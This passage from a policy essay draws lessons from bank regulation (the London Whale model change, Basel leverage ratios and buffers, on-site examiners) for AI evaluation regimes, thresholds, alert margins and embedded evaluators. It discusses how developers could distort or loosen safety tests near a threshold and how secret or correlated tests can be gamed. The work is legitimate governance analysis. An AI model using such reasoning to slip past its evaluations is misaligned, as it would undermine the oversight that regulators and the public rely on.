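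AI regulators have an option between full secrecy and full disclosure. An evaluator could publish how the test works, how it scores answers and what score crosses the threshold, but keep the questions hidden until the developer has handed over a finished model. The Fed long did something similar, testing banks' end-of-December positions against a scenario that it published the following February, when it was too late for banks to change those positions. After an AI test, the evaluator could publish some of the questions so that others could look for mistakes, but withhold any that would help somebody build a weapon.

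Many AI companies now do the opposite, relying on internal tests that the developer knows thoroughly and the public can't inspect. The developer can prepare for such a test, and outsiders have little chance of finding an error like xAI's testing of harmful requests only in English. If a test must be secret, it makes more sense to hide it from the developer than from the auditor.

### No new ruler near the line

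The London Whale case showed the danger of letting a firm change its risk model after it has breached a limit. Senator Carl Levin, who led the Senate investigation, described the incentives in a 2013 letter to bank regulators from the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. In December 2011 a senior manager at JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) proposed changing the office's models to cut its risk-weighted assets by an estimated $7 billion. His plan for changing the positions themselves would have cut risk-weighted assets by only $2 billion.

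Having a separate group approve models did not stop this. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) later found that JPMorgan was using 40 VaR models that its own review group had rejected. In another case, a CIO model was used for years without the required approval because its developers had never supplied the documents the reviewers asked for. The review group did not report this to senior management. Reviewers need the power to switch a model off, and senior managers need to know when a desk ignores them.

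Levin proposed shifting the burden of proof to banks, so that regulators would essentially bar an unconventional modelling technique until the bank had shown it was at least as accurate and reliable as the one it replaced. The natural test is to run both models on the same positions for a while. Senate investigators compared the CIO's two models and found that the old one had been much more accurate.

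Running two models side by side also lets the bank adjust the limit, so that a change of model doesn't create extra room. On the day of the change, the bank can set

$$K_{\text{new}} = K_{\text{old}} \times \frac{\mathrm{VaR}_{\text{new}}}{\mathrm{VaR}_{\text{old}}} = \$95\text{ million} \times \frac{66}{132} = \$47.5\text{ million}$$

The CIO's new VaR of $66 million would still have exceeded this limit, by the same proportion as before. If the staff believed that the old model had overstated the risk, they would have had to ask openly for a higher limit.

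The bank did apply one sensible rule of this kind. According to Levin's letter, it let the CIO divide its credit positions between two capital calculations in whichever way required the least capital, but the CIO could not move a position once it had assigned it. The CIO could therefore choose the more convenient calculation only once for each position, rather than every time the market moved.

An AI version would forbid a developer from loosening a test or threshold for a model that is near the threshold. People could disagree about what counts as "near", so the simplest rule would fix the tests, the passing scores and the amount of testing effort when the developer starts to train a model. Stricter changes could take effect at once, but all others would apply only to the next model. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to judge the models in its August 2026 report by the wording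 that applied before July 8 as well as by the new wording.

This could force a company to use a test that everyone knows is broken. An outside reviewer could allow an urgent correction if the developer published the results under both versions. The rule is also harder to apply when a developer trains its models almost continuously, because there may be no obvious starting date. Even so, it would remove much of the suspicion around honest corrections, because a company that fixed a bad measure would not benefit from the change immediately.

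Current law relies on disclosure instead. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. That helps outsiders judge a change, but it doesn't prevent a developer from relaxing a threshold the week before a release.

### Backstops that use different inputs

Banks face some crude limits that do not depend on their own models. The Basel leverage ratio requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, whether they are government bonds or risky loans. The output floor restricts how much a bank can gain from using its own models in place of the standard formulas. Risk-weighted assets (RWA) become

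$$\text{RWA} = \max\left(\text{RWA}_{\text{own models}},\; 0.725 \times \text{RWA}_{\text{standard}}\right)$$

If the standard formulas give $100 billion, a bank whose models give $60 billion has to use $72.5 billion. That bank gains nothing by making its models more optimistic, but a bank whose models give $90 billion could still gain by doing so.

The leverage ratio and the risk-based requirement each make up for a weakness in the other. The risk-based requirement makes it expensive to game the leverage ratio by swapping safe assets for risky ones, and the leverage ratio limits the damage if the risk model is wrong. Haldane and Madouros found that the leverage ratio was better than the risk-based measure at identifying the banks that later failed, which suggests that a crude measure can add information.

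Kaplan's list of several measures for AI could work in the same way if crossing the limit on any one of them had consequences. Suppose there are five measures and a developer has a 50% chance of being able to distort each one undetected. If the measures are independent, it has only a 3% chance of being able to distort all five. But if they all come from one team or from overlapping benchmarks, a developer that can distort one can probably distort the rest. More measures also produce more false alarms. If each of five independent measures has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 23%. A quick outside review is therefore a more sensible first consequence than an automatic halt.

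The best backstop shares no inputs with the main measure. Training compute and time both qualify, although compute is a poor measure of danger. Stanton reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days after training each model before letting it do research aimed at improving future models. An auditor can count days without judging what a model can do, but the company decides when training has finished, and two weeks is not very long. The waiting period that Amodei suggests for legislation would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so someone would still have to measure capabilities to decide which models it covers.

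Some researchers want to limit how much of a company's computing power goes into making AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) try to define this "capabilities" work in a way that is hard to evade. They count any computing that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety. They concede that a crisp definition is hard and want outside auditors to verify how companies classify their work.

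Legal liability is a different kind of backstop because it depends on actual harm. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits. A developer that passed every required test but ignored a known danger could then still have to pay damages. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability isn't enough on its own, and he is surely right about the worst disasters, since no company could pay for them.

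### Margins and early alerts

A firm has less reason to game a limit if the consequences begin early and grow gradually. Under the Basel rules, banks should hold a buffer of capital worth 2.5% of their risk-weighted assets above the minimum. A bank that dips into this buffer can keep operating, but it must restrict dividends and bonuses until it rebuilds the buffer.

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds apply the same idea to AI. How far below the real limit an alert should be depends partly on how noisy the test is. On xAI's dishonesty test, the standard error was about 1.6 percentage points. If a model whose true rate is exactly at the 50% limit should slip under the alert only one time in 20, the alert level has to be

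$$50\% - 1.645 \times 1.6\% \approx 47.4\%$$

Grok 4.1's score of 49% would then have led to another round of testing.

The margin must also allow for progress between tests. METR's template has the developer run quick tests each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) doubles, after each stage of later training, and before giving a model new tools. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, which means it doubles about every 3.8 months. If progress becomes twice as fast, it doubles about every 1.9 months. A developer that tested every six months would then see ninefold growth between tests, more than the sixfold margin that Anthropic promised in 2023. Unlike a calendar schedule, one based on doublings speeds up without anyone having to revise it when the company is busiest.

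Developers can game an alert threshold too, but they are less tempted to if crossing it means only more testing. The bigger danger is that people get used to alerts and ignore them, as managers did with the CIO's 330 breaches. Each alert needs a deadline and a named person who must respond, preferably someone outside the team that wants to release the model.

### Examiners inside the company

Large American banks have government examiners who work on site. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei cited them as a precedent when he committed Anthropic to hosting "embedded evaluators", who are outsiders with lasting access similar to an employee's.

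Supervision has a mixed record in banking. Mariathasan and colleagues found that banks with little capital behaved more like well-capitalised ones where there were more supervisors per bank. But the OCC's examiners at JPMorgan missed the London Whale even though they had reports of the breaches. Examiners have to ask about the warnings they receive, and they need enough expertise and independence to doubt the answers.

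Access from the inside would let evaluators find out what is hardest to learn from published reports, such as who asked for a change to a test, how many times staff ran it and what happened to the inconvenient results. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that evaluators will be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about them and talk to employees directly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company gave such access to a team from METR in October. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

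Critics doubt that this amounts to supervision. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges the ties, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees.

Gyges is right about the difference in authority. Bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and the bank can't ask them to leave, whereas METR has only the access Anthropic grants. Anthropic also redacted much of METR's November assessment. But METR publicly disagreed with the company about the AI research threshold, and an evaluator that publishes inconvenient conclusions is at least some check. Gyges wrote in September, before the redactions and the disagreement.

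An evaluator that hopes for future work from a developer also has a reason to be lenient, as rating agencies had when the firms that created mortgage securities paid for the ratings. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, but that there is no settled way of paying for independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years.

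Banking has partial remedies. Banks fund the OCC through compulsory fees, so a bank can't cut off an examiner's pay because it dislikes a finding. American law also makes senior examiners wait a year after leaving the agency before they can take a job at a bank they supervised. Governments could apply both rules to AI evaluators, assigning the evaluators themselves and funding them through a compulsory fee on developers.

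Amodei now wants some of these powers in law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control of the overall pace of progress. According to Stanton, companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block a release, or even internal training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. These decisions would follow a defined procedure so that they were not arbitrary or secret.

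That power to block would matter more than the number of evaluators on site. It would also cover companies that never volunteered for scrutiny, and Amodei argues that a single company's defection could endanger the public. Most leading developers have so far promised less than Anthropic has. Signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the accord is not a law. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 and have promised to act on AI, though one policy scholar told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto whatever they passed.
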